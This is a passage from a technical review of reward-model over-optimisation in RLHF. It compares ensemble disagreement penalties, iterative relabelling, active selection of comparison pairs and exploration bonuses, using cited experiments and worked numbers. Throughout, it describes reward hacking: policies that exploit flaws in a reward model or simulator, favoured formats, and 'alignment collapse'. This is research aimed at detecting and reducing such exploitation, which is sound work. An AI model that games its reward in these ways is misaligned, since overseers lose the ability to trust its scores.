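| Task | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
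| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on every task. But on the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty did more than correct an otherwise useful score. Typical answers follow the requested format, and in one of the team's examples the penalty demoted a long, wrong answer that did not follow it. Part of the gain may therefore come from selecting answers in the right format.

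On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 answers reached 81.0% when the small network learned to reproduce the reward model's features, but never exceeded 74.9% when it learned to reproduce the outputs of a random network. Predictors that reproduced the features more accurately tended to give worse results, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

### Disagreement between people

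So far, σ has measured disagreement between models. People also disagree, but the purpose of penalising their disagreement is different: to favour answers that few people dislike, a preference that more ratings would not change. Suppose everyone rates answer A at 7, while 75% of people rate answer B at 10 and the rest rate it at 2. B has the higher average, 8, but its standard deviation is 3.46, so subtracting even 0.3 standard deviations makes A the winner.

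A penalty for uncertainty about B's average, by contrast, shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows. With 100 raters, the standard error is 0.35, so subtracting two standard errors leaves B at 7.3, still ahead of A.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use both ideas to choose among a fixed set of answers without retraining the policy. For K candidates with n ratings each and a permitted failure probability δ, their lower-confidence score is

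average rating − c σ √(log(K/δ)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and c is a constant. (The full bound also subtracts a term that is the same for every candidate.) Their main rule instead applies the exponential formula from *A Unifying Lens* to the ratings, which penalises disagreement even when the average is known exactly. A variant finds the answers with nearly the best score under that rule and picks the one with the least disagreement.

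In tests with human raters, the variant received an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 when choosing by the mean. For the worst tenth of prompts, the average rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The improvement was 1.04 points on the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement and 0.13 on the fifth with the least. A pure preference for safe answers would normally lower the average rating, so the increase suggests that disagreement also helped identify answers whose estimated averages were too high.

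Collecting several ratings for every candidate is rarely practical. Zou and colleagues instead rewrite each answer in several ways and measure how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, which fell to 0.41 after accounting for average score and length. They recommend it for screening prompts, not for estimating the amount of disagreement.

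*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the models' uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement separately and reduces the reward for both.

### The case against pessimism

No rule based on the members' scores can protect against errors that all members share, as with candidate D earlier. Suppose each of five reward models independently overrates 10% of answers. All five then overrate only one answer in 100,000, so taking the minimum score protects well, and a search through 12,500 answers finds such an answer for about 12% of prompts. If the five models instead share a mistake that affects 1% of answers, the minimum hardly helps, because the same search finds about 125 such answers for every prompt.

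Pessimism also rejects good answers that have few similar examples in the data. Suppose one of the 1,000 rarely measured options in the example is actually worth 2, almost three times as much as A. With a penalty of four standard errors, its single measurement has only about a 1% chance of being high enough to beat A.

One alternative is to average over the ensemble without a penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains a policy to perform well on average across several plausible models of its environment. This is less pessimistic than preparing for the worst model, and the policy can adapt as it learns which model is right. A language model that returns a single answer cannot adapt this way. Averaging then means optimising μ alone, which led to over-optimisation in Coste and colleagues' noisy experiments.

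The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. If κ is too small, the lower-confidence score still overestimates some answers, and the optimiser finds them. If κ is too large, the bound 2κσ(x*) becomes loose and the ranking depends mostly on σ, so the optimiser selects the answer the members agree on most, even if it is a bad one. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable settings worked, but Yu and colleagues' method was more sensitive. On GSM8K with 512 answers, its accuracy was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

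With a fixed dataset, a team can check κ only on held-out labels, so it will probably choose a value too small for the answers an optimised policy produces.

A penalty that suits a fixed dataset can also cause problems if labelling resumes. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that fixed penalties may restrict later exploration. Its method treats optimism and pessimism as separate objectives and produces a range of policies that balance them differently. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a more serious problem in reasoning models, where conservative offline training can increase reward hacking once the policy begins to adapt online. If the policy reaches answers outside the reward model's training data at that stage, holding it closer to its reference model may not make it safer, as developers often assume it will.

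## Retraining reward models on new labels and choosing which labels to collect

A penalty on ensemble disagreement steers the policy away from answers whose reward is uncertain, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Retraining on new human comparisons can correct them if the comparisons cover the kinds of answers the policy now writes. A team can label random pairs of the policy's answers, or it can use the ensemble's disagreement to choose which pairs to label. If disagreement is used to choose labels, it doesn't have to be part of the policy's reward.

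### Four rounds of labels

Wolf and colleagues measured what repeated labelling achieves when nobody selects the pairs deliberately. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one.
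2. The team trained a new reward model, starting from the same base model each time.
3. They optimised a policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances if each round's policy restarted from the original one.

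The team compared three training sets for the reward model: only the latest comparisons, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and all comparisons pooled. Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of its advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But the version trained on only the latest 1,000 also avoided the collapse, with no more data than the first round had. The policy that wrote the answers therefore matters, as well as the number of comparisons. A run with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers would help separate the two effects, but the team did not include one.

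Gains diminished after the third round for most methods. Gao and colleagues' rough estimate of b d log k for k rounds also implies diminishing gains, since the second round adds 0.69 b d, the third 0.41 b d and the fourth 0.29 b d. The estimate divides one long path into rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues' best policies restarted each round, so only the general pattern applies to their results.

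Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every design, and part of it does not show in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues standardised the proxy and gold scores and compared their full distributions, the distributions diverged again at large KL values in every round.

### Reusing earlier reward models and policies

Pooling the data makes each round of reward-model training longer than the last. Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models and combining them by averaging their scores, averaging their weights into a single model, or taking the minimum score. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores did no better than using the latest reward model alone, and averaging the weights gave similar results. None of the three matched pooling. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the minimum improved the most and came close to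 pooling by the fourth round.

These ensembles differ from the ones in earlier sections, whose members trained on the same data or on random samples of it. Here the first reward model was not trained on answers like those of the third policy, yet the mean gives its score the same weight as the newest model's. Taking the minimum works better when an old model's score is too high, because one corrected model is enough to lower the result. But if an old model's score is too low, the minimum keeps the error however many later labels contradict it.

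Each round's starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice. When the team instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds even though the reward model had new labels. By then the policy's answers had lost much of their variety, so further training had little to select from. Starting from a weighted average of old and new policy weights gave steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

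Correcting a reward model does not automatically correct a policy that has already exploited the old one. Restarting the policy's training avoids this problem but discards whatever the policy had learned.

### When retraining reinforces an error

Wolf and colleagues connect repeated labelling to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later train on. A reward model is performatively stable if optimising a policy against it, labelling that policy's answers and retraining on those labels produces the same reward model. The theory guarantees that repeated rounds converge to a stable reward model only under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition. Even a stable reward model can be wrong about answers that the policy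 never writes, because those answers are never labelled.

The loop can also settle on a bad policy. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a policy that optimises the current reward model and ignores how its answers will change the next one. They show that the policy can exploit a flaw in the reward model and generate training data dominated by flawed answers, so that the retrained reward model keeps the flaw. They call this alignment collapse.

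Their remedy adds a term to the policy's reward that anticipates the retraining. For a reward model trained on numerical scores, a simplified version is

r(x, y) − γ (r(x, y) − f(x, y)) ‖∇r(x, y)‖²,

where f is the true objective, γ sets the size of the correction, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly a label on this answer would move its own score. The term lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones. Since f is unknown in practice, they estimate the correction from the change in an answer's score between two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a score from 3.0 to 2.4, for example, the policy treats the answer as still overrated. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this signal has a direction.

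In a ten-dimensional test problem, the standard method first moved towards the best input and then drifted away from it. The corrected method reached the best input, but this version used the true objective. In further tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true objective, and a larger reward model substantially improved the standard method. New labels cannot correct an error if the reward model cannot represent the right answer.

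The team then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model against a reward model in which only the final layers could change. On 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, a larger model judged the version with the estimated correction better than the standard run 242 times and worse 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that consulted the oracle when choosing answers won 440 times and lost 256. Both versions gave better final answers in these comparisons, but the results don't establish whether the standard run had collapsed.

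Another approach adjusts for changes in the policy's answers without collecting new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) repeatedly refit the reward model to the old comparisons, using importance weights that count comparisons more if the current policy would be more likely to write their answers. The method did significantly better than standard preference training on summaries and chatbot replies. But reweighting cannot help with kinds of answers that are missing from the old comparisons, which a policy under strong optimisation pressure may well produce.

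### Using disagreement to choose comparisons

When a policy generates several answers to a prompt, a team must choose which two to show a labeller. Labelling some pairs improves the reward model very little, such as two answers with nearly identical wording or two with an obvious winner. A team can use an ensemble to find pairs where its members disagree about which answer is better.

The studies below represent the ensemble as an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z and returns r(x, y | z) instead of r(x, y). Different values of z give different plausible scores for the same answer. In the simplest version, z is the index of an ensemble member, and the members are small heads on a shared network.

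The test of such a network is how well it predicts several choices jointly. In the earlier example, two members give one answer a 10% and a 90% chance of winning. If two people label the pair, the ensemble's predicted chance that their labels match is 82%, because each member predicts a clear winner. The chance is 50% for a pair that truly splits people evenly. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found that an ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at joint predictions.

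Several selection rules use these predictions. Suppose three members score four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Q | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| R | −1.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| S | −4.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

Infomax selects the pair for which the members' predicted choice probabilities have the largest variance. Here that is R and S, with a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.19 for P and Q. Double Thompson sampling picks two members at random and takes the answer each scores highest, drawing again if the two answers are the same, which here gives P and Q. A third rule selects the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality, which here is P and S.

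All three rules have some logic behind them. Comparing R and S would teach the reward model the most, but both are poor answers that the policy should not write anyway. Comparing P and Q helps identify the best answer. Comparing P and S provides a clear contrast between good and bad answers for a policy that learns directly from comparisons.

### Which rule works best

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the first two rules with a fixed policy. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers, ten heads scored them, and a selection rule picked two for comparison. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choice. To evaluate the trained reward model, they had it pick the best of 100 answers to each new prompt and measured how often the simulator preferred that answer to an ordinary one.

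Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about answers already known to be poor, like R and S. Double Thompson sampling matched the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. It also clearly beat the best rule based on a single reward model without uncertainty estimates, a rule that favoured answers with high predicted scores.

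One prompt in their experiment shows how estimating uncertainty helps. The simulator preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time, but both the ensemble and the single model sometimes predicted the wrong winner during training. The ensemble's interval still included the right winner, so its selection rule kept testing the preferred answer and eventually corrected the mistake, which the single model never did. An upper-confidence bonus also addresses persistent underestimates, but here the team corrected one by choosing which labels to collect.

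Liu and colleagues extended the approach to a policy that learns as the labels arrive. When real users provide the comparisons, they recommend choosing both answers by Thompson sampling, because both should be good. When paid annotators provide them, the quality of the answers matters less, so they recommend choosing only the first answer by Thompson sampling. The second is the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain.

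Liu and colleagues' tests on summaries of Reddit posts supported this. Double Thompson sampling gave the best answers during labelling, but the mixed rule produced the best final policy. Pure uncertainty came second, ahead of double Thompson sampling, which reverses the order Dwaracherla and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained the policy directly on the comparisons, and two answers of similar quality provide only a weak training signal. A fixed policy, by contrast, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

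With models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, the full method reached given win rates with a half to a fifth of the labels needed when pairs were chosen at random. Part of this saving came from extra comparisons that randomly chosen ensemble members labelled for the policy to train on, and removing them reduced performance. These artificial labels bring the members' disagreement into the policy's training, since one member's mistake can become a training example.

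Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of selecting pairs from the answers of 30 language models, with a large language model as the judge. Some standard bandit rules did worse than random selection. Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, such as P and S, gave the best results, matching or beating earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labels. One of the rules for choosing such pairs uses an upper confidence bound on the probability that one answer beats the other, so it applies optimism to the choice of pairs. Differences in quality are probably larger among answers from 30 models than among answers from one policy, which may favour this approach.

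The best rule for choosing labels depends on where the answers come from and how the policy learns. A good estimate of uncertainty does not guarantee that the selected labels will be useful.

### A policy and a reward model that learn together

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest saving. Published in March 2026, their method trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and its reward model together, on batches of 64 prompts:

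1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. Each of 100 ensemble members predicts the choice for every pair.
3. The pair with the largest variance in predicted choice goes to the labeller.
4. The reward model and the ensemble train on the 64 new labels.
5. The policy trains on the updated reward model's scores, and the next batch begins.

One prompt's task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Labeling the first pair would have provided almost no information about which answer is correct.

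The reward model has one main head and 100 ensemble members with random prior functions, all on a shared network. Together the members add well under 5% to the parameter count. Only the main head's training changes the shared network, which limits how the members' predictions can differ.

The policy trains on the main head's estimate, as The Weekly Salt's review of the work, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also reports. The reward includes no bonus or penalty for disagreement, so the policy earns no extra reward for writing an answer on which the ensemble disagrees. If such an answer is among the 16, it may go to the labeller, and the resulting label then changes the main head.

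With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Offline training here collects all the labels on the original policy's answers, then fits a reward model and optimises the policy against it.

### Online updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs

The tenfold saving is the combined effect of several changes. Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

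| Method | New labels between updates of the policy that writes answers | Pairs for labelling | Pairs for training the policy | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | No updates during collection | Random | Random | No |
| Periodic | 25,600 | Random | Random | No |
| Online | 64 | Random | Labelled pair, plus high and low scorers | Yes |
| Information-directed | 64 | Largest variance | Labelled pair, plus high and low scorers | Yes |

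Like the recipe that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, the periodic method pools all the labels and restarts the policy from its original weights. It did better than offline training. More frequent restarts would improve it further, but each requires training a new reward model and policy from scratch. The online method avoids this by adjusting the existing ones.

Updating so often created a problem of its own. In earlier online methods, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call tanking. They prevent it with what they call an affirmative nudge. For an answer y compared with y′, the policy's training signal is

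P(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε,

where P is the main head's prediction and ε is a small positive number, the nudge. A positive signal makes y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The policy trains on each pair in both orders. If P is 0.8 and there is no nudge, the signals for the two answers are +0.3 and −0.3, which sum to zero. With ε = 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25.

The nudge therefore makes the policy slightly more likely to write the sort of answers it already writes. It may work because lowering the probability of a bad answer raises the probability of everything else, including nonsense that the policy had never produced, and a net push towards sampled answers would counteract this. Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not test why. The two alternatives, a lower learning rate and a return to an earlier version of the policy, gave lower win rates.

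The nudge is the same whether the ensemble agrees or disagrees, and the online method with random pairs also has it, so the system's protection against collapse doesn't come from the ensemble. The system also penalises the policy for moving away from a running average of its recent weights. Because that average moves with the policy, the penalty slows change but doesn't keep the policy close to its original behaviour.

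The last two rows of the table give the clearest evidence for choosing labels by disagreement. Both methods update after every 64 labels and use the nudge, but the information-directed method had a clearly higher win rate. Their main heads also differ slightly, but the same change did not improve the other methods. The effect of moving from offline to online training is harder to interpret because the update schedule, the nudge and the policy's training pairs all change at once.

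The choice of infomax is also a little surprising, because it fell behind in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment. Its weakness may matter less when the policy is learning, because an improving policy produces fewer answers like R and S, so the most uncertain pair is more often one worth resolving. Asghari and colleagues do not report a comparison with double Thompson sampling that would test this.

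### The thousandfold projection

The abstract also gives a gain of 1,000 times at one million labels. This figure is an extrapolation. For each method, the team fitted the win rate after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. A method with a larger b improves faster. If b₁ belongs to the information-directed method and b₀ to offline training, equating the two curves makes the gain in efficiency proportional to n^(b₁/b₀ − 1). A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that b₁/b₀ is about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230.

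The projection compares one million labels with a billion offline ones, 5,000 times as many as the offline method used in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, every curve appeared to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. The extrapolation would be meaningless beyond such a plateau.

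All the labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It is much larger than the policy, so its preferences are hard to learn, and its choices are noisy, as people's are. But the same simulator judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator would have a higher win rate.

### Why saving labels is a different achievement

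A label-efficiency figure answers the question of how many labels a method needs to reach a given win rate. Over-optimisation concerns what happens to the true objective as the policy moves further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, d (a − b d), shows how far the two can diverge:

| Proxy | Peak gold score | Distance d at the peak | Gold score at d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
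| a = 1, b = 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| a = 2, b = 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If both proxies were trained on the same number of labels, a team that stopped each policy at its peak would find them equally label-efficient. But the second proxy's policy loses its entire gain at the distance where the first proxy's policy peaks.

Asghari and colleagues saved their offline baseline's policy every 160 steps and kept the version with the highest simulated win rate on a set of test prompts, so their results don't show any later decline. The simulated win rates of earlier online methods did fall sharply, but the results don't show whether the reward model's own score was still rising at the time, as it would be under over-optimisation. To measure over-optimisation, the team would need to plot both scores against KL divergence, as Wolf and colleagues did, for policies trained on random labels and policies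 trained on the same number of selected labels.

Selecting labels by disagreement could even leave some exploitable errors in place for longer. Suppose 4 of a policy's 16 answers use a format that every ensemble member overrates by the same amount. A random pair has a 40% chance of including exactly one of these answers, so random labelling would soon expose the error. But the members all predict the same winner for those pairs, so infomax will skip them whenever the members disagree about any other pair. Labelling some random pairs in every batch would be a simple safeguard.

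*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) provides direct evidence that win rates can hide a loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons that a judge model labelled during training. When the judge was weak, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 percentage points. The active method in the study chose the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round of labelling. The study did not test ensemble disagreement, so this result does not contradict the savings above.

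The same experiments also produced the opposite combination, in which active selection prevented a collapse but its labels were no more efficient at raising the win rate than randomly selected ones. This happened with one model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma trained to avoid harmful answers. With two of the judges, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by 9.6 to 12.4 points on average because some runs collapsed completely, while active selection kept the change within half a point. Oh and colleagues saw much smaller differences with stronger base models.

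## Adding an uncertainty bonus to the policy's reward in preference learning

The labelling methods above use disagreement only to choose which answers people judge. Other methods add uncertainty to the policy's reward, as in sequence design. Each training step then moves the policy towards answers with uncertain rewards, whether or not anyone is about to label them.

### Robots trained on the mean plus disagreement

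Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with simulated robot arms. Their method, RUNE, fits three reward models to a teacher's choices between pairs of short movement clips. At training step t, the policy's reward for action a in situation s is

μ(s, a) + κₜσ(s, a), with κₜ = κ₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ.

The experiments used an initial bonus weight κ₀ of 0.05 and three decay rates ρ between 0.00001 and 0.001. The weight halves about every 69,000 steps at the slowest rate and about every 700 at the fastest. Because each reward model's output lies between −1 and 1, the bonus never exceeds about 0.06 per action.

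The three models start from different random weights and train on the same labels in different random batches. After each labelling session, RUNE retrains them and recalculates μ and σ for all the robot's stored experience, so the policy no longer gets a bonus where the new labels have brought the models into agreement.

Liang and colleagues added the bonus to two existing methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO. PEBBLE already chose clips for labelling by disagreement, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding the bonus to the reward. The teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The table shows success rates for the smaller of two label budgets.

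| Task | Labels | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep object into hole | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Unlock door | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Open door | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Close door | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Close window | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Press button (PrefPPO) | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

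With the larger budget, the bonus helped on five tasks and made no difference on two, where both versions always succeeded. No single improvement exceeds one combined standard deviation over the five runs, so the main evidence for the bonus is that the differences consistently favor it. Tuning the decay rate may account for part of the gains, since the version without a bonus had no such setting to tune.

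The team also measured the distance between the learned reward and the true one, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. The bonus brought the learned reward closer to the true one, at least in the situations that a random policy reached.

### A bonus without an ensemble

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, developed a method for language models, VPO, that never calculates σ. It changes how the reward model is fitted, choosing the r that minimises

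ℓ(r, D) − sign × α × J*(r).

Here ℓ(r, D) is the usual training loss on the recorded choices D, which is lower when r makes those choices more probable, and α sets the strength of the extra term. J*(r) is the best result that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward:

J*(r) = max over π of [average of r(x, y) under π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The sign is +1 when labels keep arriving, which makes the fit favour reward functions under which a policy could do very well. With a fixed dataset the sign is −1, so the fit favours reward functions under which even the best policy gains little.

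To see why this needs no ensemble, suppose the labels compare answers A and B many times but never include C. Moving A's score away from B's makes the recorded choices less probable, so ℓ limits the change. Moving C's score does not affect ℓ, so the fit raises it when sign = +1 and lowers it when sign = −1. In an ensemble, the same freedom would appear as disagreement among the members about C's score.

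The Bradley-Terry model causes a complication, because adding a constant to every score leaves ℓ unchanged but raises J* by that constant. Mei and colleagues therefore require the scores to average zero over a fixed set of calibration answers, drawn from a distribution π_cal. The best policy for r satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + J*(r)

for a single prompt. Averaging both sides over the calibration answers makes the left side zero, which gives

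J*(r) = −β × average over π_cal of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

This depends only on the policy, so the method can train the policy directly, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. The extra term lowers the probability of the calibration answers when sign = +1 and raises it when sign = −1.

The slope of J* shows how each sign affects over-optimisation. If one answer's score rises slightly, J* changes at a rate of π(y | x) − π_cal(y | x). Suppose the reward overrates lists, and a policy has therefore learned to write them in 30% of its answers, compared with 5% of the calibration answers. The extra term pushes the score of lists down if sign = −1 and further up if sign = +1, in which case only labels that contradict the error can stop the increase.

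### VPO with live labels and with a fixed dataset

For the online setting, Mei and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts while a larger one supplied the labels. The win rate over the untrained policy fluctuated more with the bonus than with online DPO, especially for the larger of two values of α. Later in training, the versions with a bonus overtook online DPO. The larger α also did better than the smaller one in direct comparisons with online DPO.

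They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, with new labels from an automatic judge between rounds. The table gives results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (a win rate adjusted for length) and MT-Bench (a score out of ten). The DPO figures come from an earlier study with a similar setup.

| Round | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, VPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
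| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

After one round, VPO scored as well on AlpacaEval as DPO did after two or three, but then it stopped improving. Its advantage on MT-Bench was small. The bonus may have saved a round of labels, but it did not lead to a clearly better final model.

The offline experiment used multiple-choice science questions and three models with up to 13 billion parameters. DPO's accuracy fell significantly after 1,000 training steps and continued to fall, while VPO with the penalty (sign = −1) maintained its accuracy. This is direct evidence about over-optimisation, since correctness on the test questions does not depend on a learned judge. But it supports only the penalty, because the experiment did not test the bonus.

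### Bonuses that cancel

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that adding J* to the fit doesn't favour uncertain answers at all. Their proof for the usual KL penalty takes a few lines:

1. For a given prompt, the maximum over policies is J*(r) = β log(average of exp(r/β) under π_ref).
2. Substituting DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), for r turns exp(r/β) into π/π_ref.
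3. The average of π/π_ref under π_ref is the sum of π over all answers, which is 1.
4. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bonus is zero for every policy.

What remains is the ordinary DPO loss, and the policy trains as if there were no bonus.

The proof is consistent with Mei and colleagues' formula because the two fix the reward's additive constant differently. Step 2 chooses the constant that makes J* zero, while Mei and colleagues choose the one that makes the reward average zero over the calibration answers, which keeps their bonus from vanishing. Without calibration, adding a constant to every score can increase the bonus without limit, even though it doesn't change the policy.

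Li and colleagues also object that VPO's code uses rejected answers in place of the calibration answers, even though the average score of the rejected answers need not be zero. This objection seems too strong, because subtracting a constant can make the average score zero on any fixed set of answers. However, the theory requires a fixed set, and the rejected answers change as the policy changes.

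With some other penalties, the bonus discourages exploration. If the penalty is the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) under π_ref, which is highest when the policy equals the reference model. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives each 0.5, the derivative of the bonus with respect to the policy's probability is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the common answer and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the rare one. The bonus therefore moves the policy back toward the answer the reference model already prefers.

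Their remedy, the General Exploratory Bonus, replaces J* with a term that must push harder towards an answer the less often the reference model writes it. For the usual KL penalty, the bonus is the average of u(π(y | x)) over the reference model's answers, where u is a decreasing function such as −π or 1/π. With u = −π, the bonus pushes down each answer's probability in proportion to how often the reference model writes that answer. It pushes 100 times as hard on an answer that makes up 10% of the reference model's output as on one that makes up 0.1%.

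This family also includes the approximate bonuses that earlier methods implemented in their code. Li and colleagues compared them over three rounds of labelling with the usual KL penalty. The figures are percentage win rates over the starting model. SELM and XPO are methods similar to VPO.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
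| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The three earlier bonuses beat plain DPO in three of six comparisons, which is no better than chance. The new bonus won all six of its comparisons, by one to three percentage points.

The gains were larger on maths problems selected for difficulty. The team trained only on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts, and a program checked the answers. On three test sets, the average share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% with DPO to between 61.9% and 62.8% with the bonus. The bonus is best suited to tasks like this, where good answers are rare under the reference model and every label is reliable. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 16 attempts is correct also favours a policy that tries varied solutions.

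The definition of uncertainty has changed in the process. The General Exploratory Bonus favours answers the reference model seldom writes, and most of those are nonsense. To avoid making good answers less likely, Li and colleagues calculate the bonus only on answers that lost a comparison, so in practice it further lowers the probability of rejected answers without specifying which answers should replace them. Asghari and colleagues' nudge instead adjusted the training signal towards answers the policy had already sampled.

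### Comparisons that leave the uncertainty in place

A bonus that favours uncertain answers helps only if the next labels reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that existing methods can fail to reduce it for an extremely long time.

Their first example has three answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. The calibration distribution consists mostly of the good answer. VPO measures value relative to the calibration answers, so its bonus favours the two bad answers, whose scores relative to the good one are uncertain. VPO draws both answers for the next comparison from the current policy, so the labeller keeps comparing the two bad answers with each other, and the comparisons never show that the third is better.

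The policy has at least a 16% chance of remaining at least 0.5 below the best achievable value for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the model allows. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, which Li and Yan cite as typical, it is more than 10²¹ rounds.

Always comparing the policy's answer with one from the reference model can also fail. Suppose the reference model nearly always writes an answer worth 0, and two better answers are worth 10 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these beat the reference answer 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so thousands of labels would barely distinguish them. Compared directly, the answer worth 10 would beat the other 88% of the time.

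In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced the same problem to the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve. An error of 0.01 in the estimated chance of winning corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the score difference if the two answers are equally good, but about 1.5 if one scores 5 higher than the other. They applied the bonus to the predicted chance of beating an opponent instead of to the reward, and regularly replaced the opponent with the latest policy.

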